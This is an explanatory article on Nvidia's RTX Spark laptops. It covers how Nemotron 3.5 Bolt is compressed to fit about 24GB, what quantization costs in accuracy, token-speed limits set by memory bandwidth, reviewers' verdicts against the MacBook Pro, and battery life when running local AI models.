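### What "24GB" means in Nemotron 3.5 Bolt

The full name of Nvidia's launch model is Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB. "A9B" means that 9 billion parameters are active for each token, and "24GB" is Nvidia's target for all the memory the model uses while it runs. At four bits each, all 74 billion parameters would take up 37GB, so Nvidia meets the target by storing most of them in about two bits each.

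*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), Nvidia's technical report, breaks the total down for one conversation of up to 131,072 tokens:

| Part | Memory |
| --- | --- |
| Weights | 22.01GB |
| Conversation and working memory | 0.87GB |
| A small helper model that speeds up writing | 0.96GB |
| Total for text | 23.83GB |
| Extra for understanding images | 1.68GB |

With images, the total is about 25.5GB, so the name is accurate only for text.

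Nvidia made Bolt from Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which has 120 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each. It ranked the model's experts, the small networks inside a mixture-of-experts model, by importance and removed the lowest-ranked, leaving between 240 and 496 of the original 512 in each of the 40 expert layers. Nvidia also made the remaining experts narrower and reduced the number used for each token from 22 to nine. An automatic search chose the sizes for each layer, penalizing sizes that missed the memory target.

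Nvidia then retrained the smaller network on 120 billion tokens to predict the same next token as the original, with the same degree of confidence. Further training made it better at working with images and tools.

At that point Bolt still took up 148GB. Nvidia cut the experts, which hold most of the parameters, to 2.0625 bits each and left the other parts at 4.5 bits or more. The average follows from the formula:

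22.01GB × 8 ÷ 74 billion parameters ≈ 2.4 bits.

Rounding this coarsely damages the model a lot, so Nvidia trained the two-bit version on another 26 billion tokens. The goal this time was to make its next-token probabilities overlap as much as possible with the 16-bit version's.

### Which laptops can run Bolt?

Nvidia doesn't name any. It took its measurements on a Surface Laptop Ultra with 128GB of memory, more than five times what the model needs.

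A laptop with 24GB of memory almost certainly has too little for Bolt, despite the number in the model's name. Bartlett ran Bolt on an RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card with 24GB of its own memory. The model, with room for a novel-length conversation, left 2.4GB free. That is enough on a separate card, because Windows uses other memory, but on a 24GB RTX Spark laptop, Windows and every open program would have to fit into the remaining space.

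Nvidia seems to be cautious even about separate graphics cards. Bartlett points out that the instructions published with the model start at 32GB cards and half the maximum conversation length.

An RTX Spark laptop with 32GB should be able to run Bolt, since the 23.8GB it needs for text leaves about 8GB for Windows. But someone who wants to keep an agent running all day while they edit photographs would be much better off with 48GB. For 24GB laptops, Unsloth offers a 20.7GB version that cuts some of the experts further, to about one bit. Unsloth lists 24GB as the minimum for this version, but that leaves very little for Windows, and the accuracy is likely to suffer more.

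### How much accuracy does quantization cost?

Nvidia tested Bolt on 14 measures before and after quantization. Scores fell on 11, by about three points on average, stayed the same on one and rose on two. The table shows five of the results, along with those of the original model.

| Test | Super VL, 120 billion parameters, 16 bits | Bolt, 74 billion, 16 bits | Bolt, 74 billion, about 2 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
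| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90.8 | 88.8 | 86.4 |
| Finding facts on the web (BrowseComp) | 71.5 | 70.0 | 66.8 |
| Work in a command line (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 61.9 | 53.9 | 51.0 |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 57.4 | 50.3 | 50.9 |
| Factual knowledge (AA-Omniscience) | 26.0 | 21.8 | 16.9 |
| Size of the weights | 240GB | 148GB | 22GB |

These losses are small for a model that shrank to less than a sixth of its size. Cutting it from 120 to 74 billion parameters lowered its score on the command-line test by eight points, and quantization lowered it by only three.

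The two-bit version lost the most in factual knowledge, where its correct answers fell by more than a fifth, though it gave fewer made-up answers than the 16-bit version. It is probably better suited to an agent that looks things up than to someone asking history questions without an internet connection.

Nvidia argues that a large model in two bits is a better use of memory than a smaller one in four, and its results support that. Bolt scored higher than Qwen3.6 35B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 11 of the 14 measures, even though Nvidia tested Qwen at 16 bits, where it takes up 70GB. One of those wins is doubtful, because Qwen's published score on that measure is much higher than the one Nvidia could reproduce. Bolt did less well in Bartlett's independent test, where it only tied with a 35-billion-parameter model at classifying 47 requests. But that test is small and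 narrow, and provides little evidence about long tasks with tools.

Bolt's results may not apply to other two-bit models, because few developers can afford to retrain a model after quantizing it. A version that a volunteer has rounded to two bits without retraining will probably lose more accuracy.

Small models can also lose their advantage at four bits. The Korean developer site PyTorchKR discusses Nvidia's figures for Bolt E4B in *NVIDIA, 4GB VRAM에서 동작하는 대화형 에이전트용 소형 모델 Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B* (2026). At 16 bits, the model beat two similar ones on 15 of 21 tests. At four bits, which is how people would run it, it came first on only 11. It came first on none of the four tests that involve using tools over several turns, which is a weakness in a model that Nvidia promotes for agents.

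### Compared with a separate graphics card

Many gaming laptops have a graphics card with 8GB of memory. The conversation and working memory take 2GB, which leaves 6GB for the weights, enough for 10 billion parameters at 4.8 bits each. A laptop with an RTX 5070 Ti, which costs about as much as the cheapest RTX Spark models, has 12GB on its card and can hold about 17 billion parameters.

The cheapest RTX Spark laptops, with 24GB of memory, can hold a model of about 23 billion parameters. That isn't much larger than what a 12GB graphics card can hold, because Windows uses some of the laptop's 24GB. A 24GB graphics card, such as the RTX 5090 in Nvidia-based laptops, can hold as large a model as a 32GB RTX Spark laptop.

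Unified memory makes a much bigger difference in the more expensive versions. A 64GB RTX Spark laptop can hold a model more than twice as large as one that fits on a 24GB laptop graphics card, and a 128GB version can hold one more than five times as large. No laptop graphics card can hold a model nearly that large. Gaming laptops are therefore also worth considering for anyone thinking of buying a 24GB RTX Spark laptop to run models at home.

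### Can the laptops run 120 billion parameters?

RTX Spark laptops with 128GB of memory can run a model with 120 billion parameters. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which is exactly that size, needs 72GB for its weights. Allowing 8GB for Windows leaves 48GB for long conversations and other programs. Nvidia (2026) also lists the DGX Spark, which has 128GB and a closely related chip, among the platforms for this model.

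According to the table, a 64GB laptop has 54GB for the weights, or 3.6 bits per parameter. An ordinary four-bit version of the model is too large for that, but a three-bit version would take up 45GB and fit. With 48GB, the model would need to be compressed about as strongly as Bolt. A 32GB laptop would have only about 1.5 bits for each parameter, and a 24GB laptop less than one.

Nvidia's figure is also lower than what the laptops with the most memory could hold. At three bits per parameter instead of four, DeepSeek V4 Flash's 284 billion parameters would take up 106.5GB. The model would fit if Windows lets the graphics processor use that much memory, though with little room for anything else.

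A 128GB laptop can't hold both the largest advertised 3D scene and the 72GB model, however. According to the launch announcement that Gibson reported, the laptops can render 3D scenes of up to 90GB, and their shared memory lets demanding creative projects and local AI models run simultaneously. A 90GB scene and the 72GB model would need 162GB, plus memory for Windows. With Bolt instead of the 72GB model, the total, including Windows, would be about 122GB, which would just fit in 128GB.

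## How fast were the laptops in tests?

Reviewers found RTX Spark laptops fast at local AI and graphics, but less impressive at everyday work that relies on a single processor core. The laptops' token speeds are unconfirmed. Two small desktops with the same chip generated about 13 tokens per second with a 27-billion-parameter model, and a laptop is probably almost as fast because memory bandwidth is the main limit on speed.

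### Why memory bandwidth limits text generation

Since the chip reads all of the active parameters from memory for each token it writes, its highest possible speed is roughly

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the active parameters.

Reports in June put RTX Spark's bandwidth at 300GB per second. The memory in Lenovo's laptops supports that figure, since it makes 9,400 million transfers per second on each data line. If the N1X has 256 data lines, like the closely related chip in the DGX Spark, the total is

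9,400 million × 256 lines ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 301GB per second.

The DGX Spark has slower memory, which Nvidia rates at 273GB per second. The bandwidth of the 18-core N1X is unconfirmed. If Nvidia gave that version fewer data lines, it would write more slowly than the 20-core version even in the same laptop.

A "dense" model uses all of its parameters for every token. With 70 billion parameters at four bits each, the chip has to read 35GB per token, so the ceiling is

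300 ÷ 35 ≈ 8.6 tokens per second.

Mixture-of-experts models have much higher ceilings for their size. The table shows the ceiling at an assumed 300GB per second, both for exactly four bits per parameter and for the 4.8 bits that "four-bit" models typically average.

| Model | Active parameters | Ceiling at 4 bits (tokens per second) | Ceiling at 4.8 bits (tokens per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
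| Any dense model with 70 billion parameters | 70 billion | 8.6 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B (dense) | 27 billion | 22 | 19 |
| Any model with 9 billion active parameters | 9 billion | 67 | 56 |
| gpt-oss 120b, from OpenAI | 5.1 billion | 118 | 98 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | About 3 billion | 200 | 167 |

The OpenAI model is much larger than the 70-billion-parameter one, but its maximum possible speed is almost 14 times as high. For anyone buying 128GB of memory for AI, a model's active parameters therefore matter as well as its total size. A dense model that took up 118GB could generate at most 2.5 tokens per second, which is slower than most people read.

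Long conversations lower the ceiling because the chip also has to read the stored keys and values for each new token. Nemotron 3.5 Bolt stores 1.07GB of them for a novel-length conversation. For a model with 9 billion active parameters at four bits and a cache of that size, the ceiling falls from 67 to

300 ÷ (4.5 + 1.07) ≈ 54 tokens per second.

Bolt itself should have a higher ceiling than this, since most of its parameters take up only about two bits.

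A small helper model can also raise the speed. It predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass through its parameters. If the main model accepts several predictions, the chip produces several tokens for one reading of the memory. The gain depends on how predictable the text is, so computer code, which has many repeated patterns, often benefits more than a story.

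### Measured speeds on the same chip

StorageReview, a site that tests computer hardware, ran Qwen3.8 27B on four small desktops. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) compares the results. Two of the desktops, ASUS's ProArt GR1X and MSI's EdgeMesa N, use RTX Spark. The Dell desktop uses the GB10 chip from the DGX Spark, and the Corsair has a separate Intel graphics card.

All four ran the model in llama.cpp with Q4_K_M, a common form of four-bit quantization. At 4.8 bits per parameter, the model takes up 16.2GB. The ceilings in the table were calculated from that size and each machine's bandwidth.

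| Desktop | Bandwidth | Ceiling (tokens per second) | Measured, one request | Share of ceiling | Measured, eight requests in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASUS ProArt GR1X (RTX Spark) | About 300GB/s | 18.5 | 13.1 | 71% | 40.0 |
| MSI EdgeMesa N (RTX Spark) | About 300GB/s | 18.5 | 13.0 | 70% | 39.8 |
| Dell with GB10, 64GB | 273GB/s | 16.9 | 11.0 | 65% | 35.3 |
| Corsair FlexPrime V20C (Intel graphics) | 608GB/s | 37.5 | 19.8 | 53% | 35.4 |

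The RTX Spark desktops reached about 70% of their ceiling, a good result because the chip also has to do the arithmetic and can't keep the memory in constant use. This result also makes the 300GB figure more believable, because if the ASUS had the DGX Spark's bandwidth, its speed would have been 78% of its ceiling, well above the Dell's share with the same kind of chip.

The comparison isn't exact because the RTX Spark machines ran Windows and the other two ran Linux. The prompt lengths may also have differed, since the Dell and the Corsair were tested with 8,192-token prompts and the length for the RTX Spark machines is unconfirmed. If the RTX Spark machines had much shorter prompts, that would explain part of their lead over the Dell.

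Corsair's machine has twice the bandwidth but was only about 50% faster with one request. Software could be part of the reason, because llama.cpp ran the model differently on the Intel card than on the Nvidia chips.

At 13 tokens per second, a chatbot writes faster than most people read, but an agent that wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning and code before finishing a task would spend almost 13 minutes on the writing alone. A model with 9 billion active parameters might write as many tokens in three to five minutes, though it could give worse answers or need more steps.

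If a dense 70-billion-parameter model also reached 70% of its ceiling, it would generate about five tokens per second. That is roughly reading speed, which is tolerable for occasional questions.

With eight requests at once, the ASUS produced 40 tokens per second in total, or five per request. The total is more than twice the maximum possible for a single request, because the chip can read a parameter once and use it for all eight. An agent that divides a job among eight smaller agents could therefore finish about three times as fast as one that does the parts in turn, if the parts are independent.

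### Compared with AMD and separate graphics cards

AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395, which also supports up to 128GB of unified memory, has a bandwidth of 256GB per second, so its maximum text generation speed is about 15% lower than RTX Spark's for any given model. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review*, the Nvidia desktop beat the AMD chip. The review measured prompt reading and text generation separately, which is sensible because a chip can be much better at one than the other. Because the two chips have similar bandwidths, Nvidia's advantage is probably greater for reading prompts.

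A separate graphics card has its own, faster memory. The memory in the laptop version of Nvidia's RTX 5090 is rated at 896GB per second, so the card could generate at most about 55 tokens per second with the 16.2GB Qwen model, three times RTX Spark's maximum. But the card has only 24GB of memory, so the RTX Spark laptop is faster with models too large to fit in it.

### Reading a long prompt

The time a model takes to read the prompt depends mainly on the chip's arithmetic speed. Each token needs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every active parameter. For an 8,192-token prompt and a dense model with 27 billion parameters, this comes to

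2 × 27 billion × 8,192 ≈ 442 trillion operations.

RTX Spark's peak is about 500 trillion operations per second in FP4 without sparsity. But many programs convert four-bit parameters to longer numbers before multiplying them. If the peak halves each time the number of bits doubles, it is about 125 trillion at 16 bits. The table gives the shortest possible reading times at both speeds.

| Prompt | Active parameters | At the FP4 peak | At the 16-bit peak |
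| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,192 tokens, a long article | 27 billion | 0.9 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| 131,072 tokens, a novel | 27 billion | 14 seconds | 57 seconds |
| 131,072 tokens, a novel | 9 billion | 5 seconds | 19 seconds |

Actual times will be longer because no program keeps a chip at its peak speed, and the model also has to compare the tokens with one another, which adds a lot of work in a novel-length text. The 18-core version has one-sixth fewer graphics cores, so it would need at least 20% longer at the same clock speed. Measured reading times for the laptops are unconfirmed.

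The wait is shorter for follow-up questions about the same document, because the program can reuse the stored keys and values and process only the new question. Agents benefit less if they keep opening new files.

Image generators also depend mainly on arithmetic, because they refine the whole picture at every step. RTX Spark should suit them well, but the laptops' time per image is unconfirmed.

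### Power limits and cooling

ASUS's and MSI's desktops differed by less than 1% in StorageReview's tests. They have the same chip and memory, so they should perform about the same as long as both can cool the chip properly.

Laptops have less room for cooling than desktops, so the chip gets much less power in them. This should slow text generation for a single user only a little, because that depends more on memory bandwidth than on power. It should slow long prompts, image generation, 3D rendering and games much more, because they use the graphics cores heavily.

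The desktop results are therefore a reasonable guide to how fast a laptop writes, but not to how fast it does everything else. Timm's *MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ mit Nvidia RTX Spark im Test* compares MSI's desktop with the ProArt P16 for this reason.

It is hard to rank the laptops by speed because their power limits are unconfirmed. At 18mm, the Surface is thicker than the ProArt P16, which gives Microsoft more room for cooling. But Microsoft may have used that room to make the laptop quieter rather than faster.

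Killian found HP's OmniBook Ultra 16 cool and quiet. HP may have achieved this with good cooling, a modest power limit or both. To tell which, a reviewer would have to run a heavy job for perhaps half an hour and check whether the speed drops.

### Which laptops did reviewers test?

Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra received the most attention. Reviewers also tested ASUS's ProArt P16 and HP's OmniBook Ultra 16.

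| Laptop | Reviewed version | Main strength | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra | 20 cores, 128GB | Local AI | Single-core speed and games |
| ASUS ProArt P16 | Unconfirmed | Graphics | Unconfirmed |
| HP OmniBook Ultra 16 | $6,229 version | Local AI | Web and office programs |

No independent tests have been confirmed for the Dell, Lenovo or MSI laptops, the smaller ASUS and HP models, or any laptop with the 18-core chip, so the $2,599.99 Surface may not perform like the reviewed models.

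Reviewers were most enthusiastic about the laptops' AI performance. Tom's Hardware, in *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra*, called the platform impressive for running AI models locally. Chiappetta (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks*, described its AI and graphics performance as "class-leading". Killian, who writes for the same site as Chiappetta, praised how the HP ran local AI but thought its price would be hard to justify for other uses. The HP cost $329 more than the 128GB Surface.

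TweakPC's summary of the first German reviews, *Nvidia RTX Spark im Test* (2026), similarly says that the unified memory makes the laptops interesting for local AI, but that an Intel or AMD computer with a separate graphics card is much better value for games and ordinary programs. TweakPC lists up to 96GB of memory rather than 128GB. The 96GB may be the most that Windows lets the graphics processor use. If so, DeepSeek V4 Flash would not fit even at three bits per parameter.

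### A processor with many cores but slow single-core work

Chiappetta found the chip strong in programs that use many CPU cores at once but weak in those that use only one. Hellard also considered low single-core performance one of the Surface's main drawbacks in *The Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra has all the on-device AI you devs* (2026).

Many ordinary tasks can't use all 20 cores. A web page runs most of its code on one core, for example, and a spreadsheet may have to calculate one cell before it can start on the next. This probably explains why Killian found the HP underwhelming in web and office programs despite its price. It would still be fast enough for email, but a much cheaper laptop could feel just as quick, or quicker.

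Video editors and programmers may notice the weakness less, because exporting a video or compiling a large program can use many cores. Much creative software also uses the graphics processor. Quijano (2026), in *First look at the Asus ProArt P16 powered by Nvidia’s RTX Spark*, credited ASUS's laptop with "serious GPU muscle" and called the software promising, which suggests that some of it wasn't ready yet.

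### Games and software that has trouble

Reviewers disagreed about games. Tom's Hardware concluded from its first tests that gaming wasn't one of the Surface's strengths. TechRadar's *After more than a week of living and breathing Nvidia’s RTX Spark* recommended the chip as an all-round package for games, creative work and AI-assisted programming.

Both opinions are reasonable. RTX Spark has unusually powerful integrated graphics, which will please someone who works on the laptop and plays games in the evening. But most Windows games are built for x86 processors and have to be translated to run on it, and some rely heavily on a single CPU core.

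Barr tested the 128GB Surface for more than a week for *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra Review* (2026). Some demanding programs, especially games, took longer to load than on an Intel or AMD computer. Barr attributes the delay to code translation and also mentions software bugs. The delay recurred after the first start, even though Windows can save and reuse translated code.

Incompatible anti-cheat software is a bigger problem than slow loading because it can make an online game unplayable. Chiappetta lists it among the platform's drawbacks, though it affects only some games. It makes sense for buyers to check first whether the games they already play, particularly competitive ones, are compatible.

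The same goes for work programs that install their own drivers, such as some security software, and for older audio equipment or specialized scanners, which can be useless if a driver is missing.

### Is it a match for the MacBook Pro?

In *I've lived with Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra*, Bowden (2026) made the most favorable comparison and thought the Surface was the closest Windows had come to a MacBook Pro, but still not quite the best alternative to one. In *Surface Laptop Ultra review*, Hardawar (2026) called it the most powerful Surface yet but concluded that it lagged behind Apple.

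Both reviewers liked the laptop, and neither put it ahead of the MacBook Pro. Their verdicts sound different mainly because one compared it with earlier Windows laptops and the other with Apple's best.

Apple's advantage is clearest in the CPU. Tom's Guide's *I benchmarked Nvidia's RTX Spark* said Apple "wins the CPU war", and Barr found the M5 Max MacBook Pro beat the Surface in raw CPU speed.

The graphics results are harder to reconcile. Tom's Guide singled out Nvidia's GPU for praise, but Barr found it slower than the M5 Max's. Apple sells several chips, which may partly explain the difference. In June, Notebookcheck's *Nvidia N1X far behind Apple M5 Max* predicted from comparable chips' results that RTX Spark would be far behind the M5 Max, which fits Barr's finding. The Surface may still beat a MacBook Pro with a slower chip, such as the M5 Pro that Microsoft chose for its comparison.

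The results also depend on the program used for testing. Some 3D programs run especially well on Nvidia's graphics processors, and programs that need CUDA can't use a Mac's graphics processor.

An Apple Max chip is probably faster than RTX Spark at writing text with a local model. Even the older M4 Max has a bandwidth of 546GB per second, which limits it to 34 tokens per second with Qwen3.8 27B, compared with a limit of 18.5 for RTX Spark. Nvidia's chip may do better with long prompts and images, which depend more on arithmetic speed. No direct test of the same model on the Surface and an M5 Max MacBook Pro has been confirmed.

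The Surface is also thicker than the 14-inch and 16-inch MacBook Pros. Barr gives its weight as 4.5 pounds (2.04kg), nearly a pound more than some 14-inch models and only slightly less than the 16-inch model. Barr still wrote that it "may be my favorite laptop I've used all year" and gave it an Editor's Choice award, praising its build quality and its combination of power and portability.

Udinmwen (2026), in *'It's a beast, but not at everything'*, read the available Surface reviews and concluded that the laptop met expectations for buyers who were very interested in local AI. Interest in local AI is a fair test for anyone who could use either a Surface or a MacBook Pro. People who depend on CUDA or Windows programs have a good reason to choose the Surface even if a MacBook Pro is faster. A writer who mostly uses a browser has little reason to pay for either.

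## How long did they run on battery?

Microsoft says its Surface Laptop Ultra can play video for up to 15 hours or browse the web for up to 12. Most reviewers were disappointed with the Surface's battery life, and reviewers who compared RTX Spark laptops with Apple's found that Apple's lasted longer. The laptops seem to lose very little speed when unplugged, but running at full speed drains the battery quickly. With an AI model working continuously, even a large battery would probably last only one to two hours.

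### Battery capacity and "all-day" claims

Makers state a battery's capacity in watt-hours (Wh). A 60Wh battery can supply 60 watts for one hour, or 6 watts for ten hours.

Only MSI's laptop has a confirmed battery capacity, 99.9Wh. MSI almost certainly chose that number because airlines generally let passengers carry lithium-ion batteries of up to 100Wh without special approval. Laptop makers rarely exceed that limit, so the other laptops' batteries are unlikely to hold more than MSI's, and those in the smaller laptops may well hold much less.

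| Laptop | Battery capacity | Maker's claim | Independent evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASUS ProArt P16 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Shorter battery life than rivals with Apple and Qualcomm chips |
| HP OmniBook Ultra 16 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | "Mediocre" |
| Lenovo Yoga Pro 9n | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Lost 10% every 10 minutes in a demanding game |
| Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra | Unconfirmed | Up to 15 hours of video or 12 of web browsing | Enough for a work day, but disappointing to most reviewers |
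| MSI Prestige N16 Flip AI+ | 99.9Wh | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

All three are unconfirmed for Dell's XPS 16 Creator Edition, ASUS's ProArt P14, HP's OmniBook X 14 and Lenovo's convertible. Independent battery results are also unconfirmed for any laptop with the 18-core chip.

Nvidia advertises "All-Day Battery Life" for RTX Spark in general. The phrase has no standard meaning, and could refer to eight office hours or 16 waking hours, spent showing documents or rendering 3D scenes. Nvidia seems to distinguish all-day use from continuous work, since it promises "slim laptops that last all day" but advertises the compact desktops, which are always plugged in, for running agents "around the clock."

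Microsoft is more careful in its advice on choosing a Surface. It promises "all-day battery life" for the ordinary Surface Laptop but describes the Ultra as built for heavier work.

### What Microsoft's 15 hours measures

Microsoft played a 1080p video stored on the laptop, at 24 frames per second, until the battery was empty. It set the screen to 150 nits, turned off automatic brightness and left everything else at the default settings. The laptop was a preproduction Surface with the 6,144-core GPU, 64GB of memory and a 1TB drive.

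Playing a video is a very light task for a modern laptop because a small dedicated circuit decodes the video, leaving most of the CPU and GPU idle. The Wi-Fi was connected but barely used, since the file was already on the drive. The screen was also fairly dim at 150 nits, which is comfortable in a softly lit room, but many people would turn it up near a window.

The 15 hours also give a rough idea of how little power the laptop used. Even if the Surface has a 100Wh battery, its average draw during the test was only

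100Wh ÷ 15 hours ≈ 6.7 watts

for the whole machine, including the screen. With a smaller battery, it was lower still. Nvidia rates the chip alone at 45 to 80 watts, so it was nearly idle.

Microsoft got the 12-hour figure by repeatedly opening 12 popular websites in several browser tabs, with the same brightness and hardware. This is closer to how people use a laptop than the video test, and it used 25% more power. A real working day might add video calls, a brighter screen or x86 programs that Windows has to translate, all of which use more power.

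These two figures may not apply to the other versions. The 128GB model has more memory chips to power, which probably shortens its battery life a little. The 24GB model has a smaller GPU, but the GPU does so little in these tests that the difference in battery life may be hard to notice.

### What reviewers found

Only Barr clearly praised the Surface's battery, listing "battery life to handle a work day" among the laptop's strengths. Barr also thought RTX Spark laptops in general didn't sacrifice battery life for speed.

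Three other reviewers were less happy with the battery life. Hellard called it disappointing, and Freedman (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra review* that it "could be better". In *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra with the Nvidia RTX Spark chip isn't the MacBook Pro killer I hoped for*, Hanson (2026) found it "drastically shorter than the MacBook Pro's".

These opinions don't necessarily conflict, because a laptop that lasts nine hours gets through a working day but is still disappointing next to one that lasts 15 or 20. Reviewers also use different tests and brightness settings. The exact hours they measured are unconfirmed, so it is impossible to say whether the Surface fell short of Microsoft's claims, or by how much.

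The other laptops fared similarly. Killian listed "mediocre battery life" as a weakness of HP's OmniBook Ultra 16. Chiappetta, writing about the whole RTX Spark platform for the same site, called its battery life "decent". Windows Central's *ASUS’s ProArt P16 RTX Spark review* concluded that the laptop's battery life fell short of Apple's M5 and Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2.

The comparison with Qualcomm is more informative because Snapdragon laptops also run Windows on an Arm processor. They last longer than the ProArt, so Windows on Arm can't be the cause of the shortfall. The most likely cause is the ProArt's chip, since a large GPU and fast memory use some power even when lightly used. A different screen or battery size could also explain part of the difference.

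Windows Central says the 128GB ProArt comes only with a 4K screen, which it considers unnecessary. A sharper screen usually needs more power, so the version best suited to large AI models may have the shortest battery life.

Timm's *RTX Spark (N1X) im Test* also tested the ProArt P16's battery life, power draw and gaming speed when unplugged. Those results would be especially useful because estimating battery life for other kinds of work requires knowing the power draw. The figures are unconfirmed.

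### Do the laptops slow down when unplugged?

Many gaming laptops are much slower on battery. A fast separate graphics chip can use 150 watts or more by itself, which is more than most laptop batteries can comfortably supply, so the laptop slows down when unplugged. RTX Spark needs at most about 80 watts for the CPU and GPU together, so Nvidia's claim that a laptop can run the chip at full speed on battery is plausible.

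Microsoft has published the most detailed figures. It ran 20 standard benchmarks on a pre-release Surface, both plugged in and on battery. On battery, the laptop kept between 95.6% and 101.0% of its plugged-in score, averaging 99.6%. Scores above 100% reflect normal variation between runs. Even the largest drop, 4.4%, would be hard to notice, because it would add less than three minutes to a job that takes an hour on mains power.

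Independent reviewers broadly agree with Nvidia's claim. The tester in Tom's Guide's *I didn’t believe an Nvidia RTX Spark laptop*, published a week before sales began, doubted it but was "swiftly proven wrong". Barr also praised the Surface's strong unplugged performance. HotHardware ran its own tests on battery power for both Chiappetta's and Killian's reviews. The workloads in the independent tests and the size of any performance drop are unconfirmed.

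Microsoft ran its speed test in the "Best Performance" power mode but its battery tests on the default settings, so the two sets of figures don't describe the laptop in the same state. An owner who leaves Windows on its default settings may see a larger drop in speed, and one who switches to Best Performance may get less than 12 hours of browsing.

Most benchmarks also finish within minutes. Microsoft's figures don't show whether the Surface keeps its full speed for an hour, or with only 10% of its battery left.

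### How long could an AI model run?

Running time is the battery's capacity divided by the laptop's average power draw. Running an AI model continuously takes far more power than playing a video, and the battery will drain quickly because the laptop doesn't slow down to save energy.

The Surface is the only one of these laptops with a reported power draw under heavy load. It used about 50 watts in Cinebench, a test that renders a 3D scene on the CPU, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Cinebench score spotted, matches the Apple M3 MAX*. The laptop was an early sample with unfinished drivers and a hidden high-performance setting. Running a language model would mainly use the GPU and memory, so it could draw more or less power.

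If the 50 watts were for the chip alone, the screen, drive and other parts might add 10. With a 100Wh battery, the Surface would then last

100Wh ÷ 60 watts ≈ 1.67 hours,

or one hour and 40 minutes. If the 50 watts already included everything, it would last two hours. An 80Wh battery would reduce these times by a fifth.

The table shows how the estimate changes with the chip's power, again assuming 10 watts for the rest of the laptop and a 100Wh battery.

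| Chip power | Whole laptop | Running time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45 watts, the bottom of Nvidia's range | 55 watts | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 50 watts, as reported in Cinebench | 60 watts | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 80 watts, the top of Nvidia's range | 90 watts | 1 hour 7 minutes |

The last row may be realistic for the Surface. Notebookcheck described a leaked screenshot from a Surface that showed power limits of 80 watts for long jobs and 95 watts for short bursts. Processing long prompts and generating images are more likely to reach those limits than generating text.

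Nvidia's Mark Aevermann gave a similar estimate before the launch, saying in PC Gamer's *Nvidia RTX Spark's gaming battery life* that any laptop drawing the maximum from its battery lasts only "45 minutes to an hour". Emptying a 100Wh battery in that time takes 100 to 133 watts, somewhat more than the power draw in the last row of the table.

There is no confirmed test of a language model or an agent running on battery. The closest is in *Ray tracing ate 10% of my battery every 10 minutes*, where Hunt (2026) played a game on Lenovo's Yoga Pro 9n with ray tracing, a realistic but very demanding way of calculating light. The game used 10% of the battery every 10 minutes, so a full battery would last an hour and 40 minutes, the same as the estimate for the Surface. The match is partly luck, since the Lenovo's battery capacity is unconfirmed and the test ran a game rather than a language model,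 but it suggests that the estimate is in the right range.

Hunt was about to take the laptop on a ten-hour road trip, and playing that game all the way would use six full charges. Limiting the frame rate can help a lot. PC Gamer noted that with such a limit, handheld consoles with Intel's G3 Extreme chip can last up to five hours in demanding games and 11 in an older one.

### How much AI work fits in one charge?

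The RTX Spark desktops ran Qwen3.8 27B at 13 tokens per second. At that speed, a laptop drawing 60 watts could generate about 78,000 tokens on a 100Wh battery. An agent that generated 10,000 tokens for one task would use about 13% of the charge.

A mixture-of-experts model with only 9 billion active parameters is faster and might use just 3 to 5% of the battery for the same number of tokens.

Most people don't keep a model busy all the time. The next table assumes that the Surface has a 100Wh battery and draws 8.3 watts while browsing the web (based on Microsoft's claim of 12 hours) and 60 watts when a model is working.

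| Share of the time that the model is working | Running time |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12 hours |
| 5%, such as a 30-second answer every ten minutes | About 9 hours 10 minutes |
| 25% | About 4 hours 40 minutes |
| 50% | About 2 hours 55 minutes |
| All of it | 1 hour 40 minutes |

Someone who asks a local chatbot a few questions an hour could probably still get through a working day. A programmer whose agent works half the time would need to plug in before lunch. Agents that run for hours in the background, which Nvidia and Microsoft promote heavily, are better suited to a laptop that is plugged in.

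A lower power mode might let a laptop generate more text per charge, since the model's writing speed depends little on the chip's power. If the mode cut the laptop's draw from 60 to 40 watts and slowed the model by 10%, a 100Wh battery would last two and a half hours, long enough to generate about 105,000 tokens, 35% more than at full power. The mode would help less with images and long prompts. The real savings are unconfirmed, but an owner could easily test them.

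### Charging

Microsoft includes a 140-watt USB-C charger with the Surface, although in some countries only with certain versions. Fast charging requires a charger of at least 115 watts. A steady 140 watts would fill a 100Wh battery in 43 minutes, but actual charging takes longer because batteries charge more slowly as they fill up and some energy turns into heat. The Surface's actual charging time is unconfirmed, as are the chargers and charging speeds of the other makers' laptops.

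A weaker USB-C charger may be enough for browsing but not for running AI models. Many ordinary laptops come with 65-watt chargers. If an RTX Spark laptop used 60 watts to run a model, such a charger would leave only 5 watts to charge the battery. If it used 90 watts, the battery would supply the other 25 and be empty after about four hours, even with the laptop plugged in. Airline seat sockets often supply less than 100 watts, so someone using a local model on a long flight should start with a full battery.
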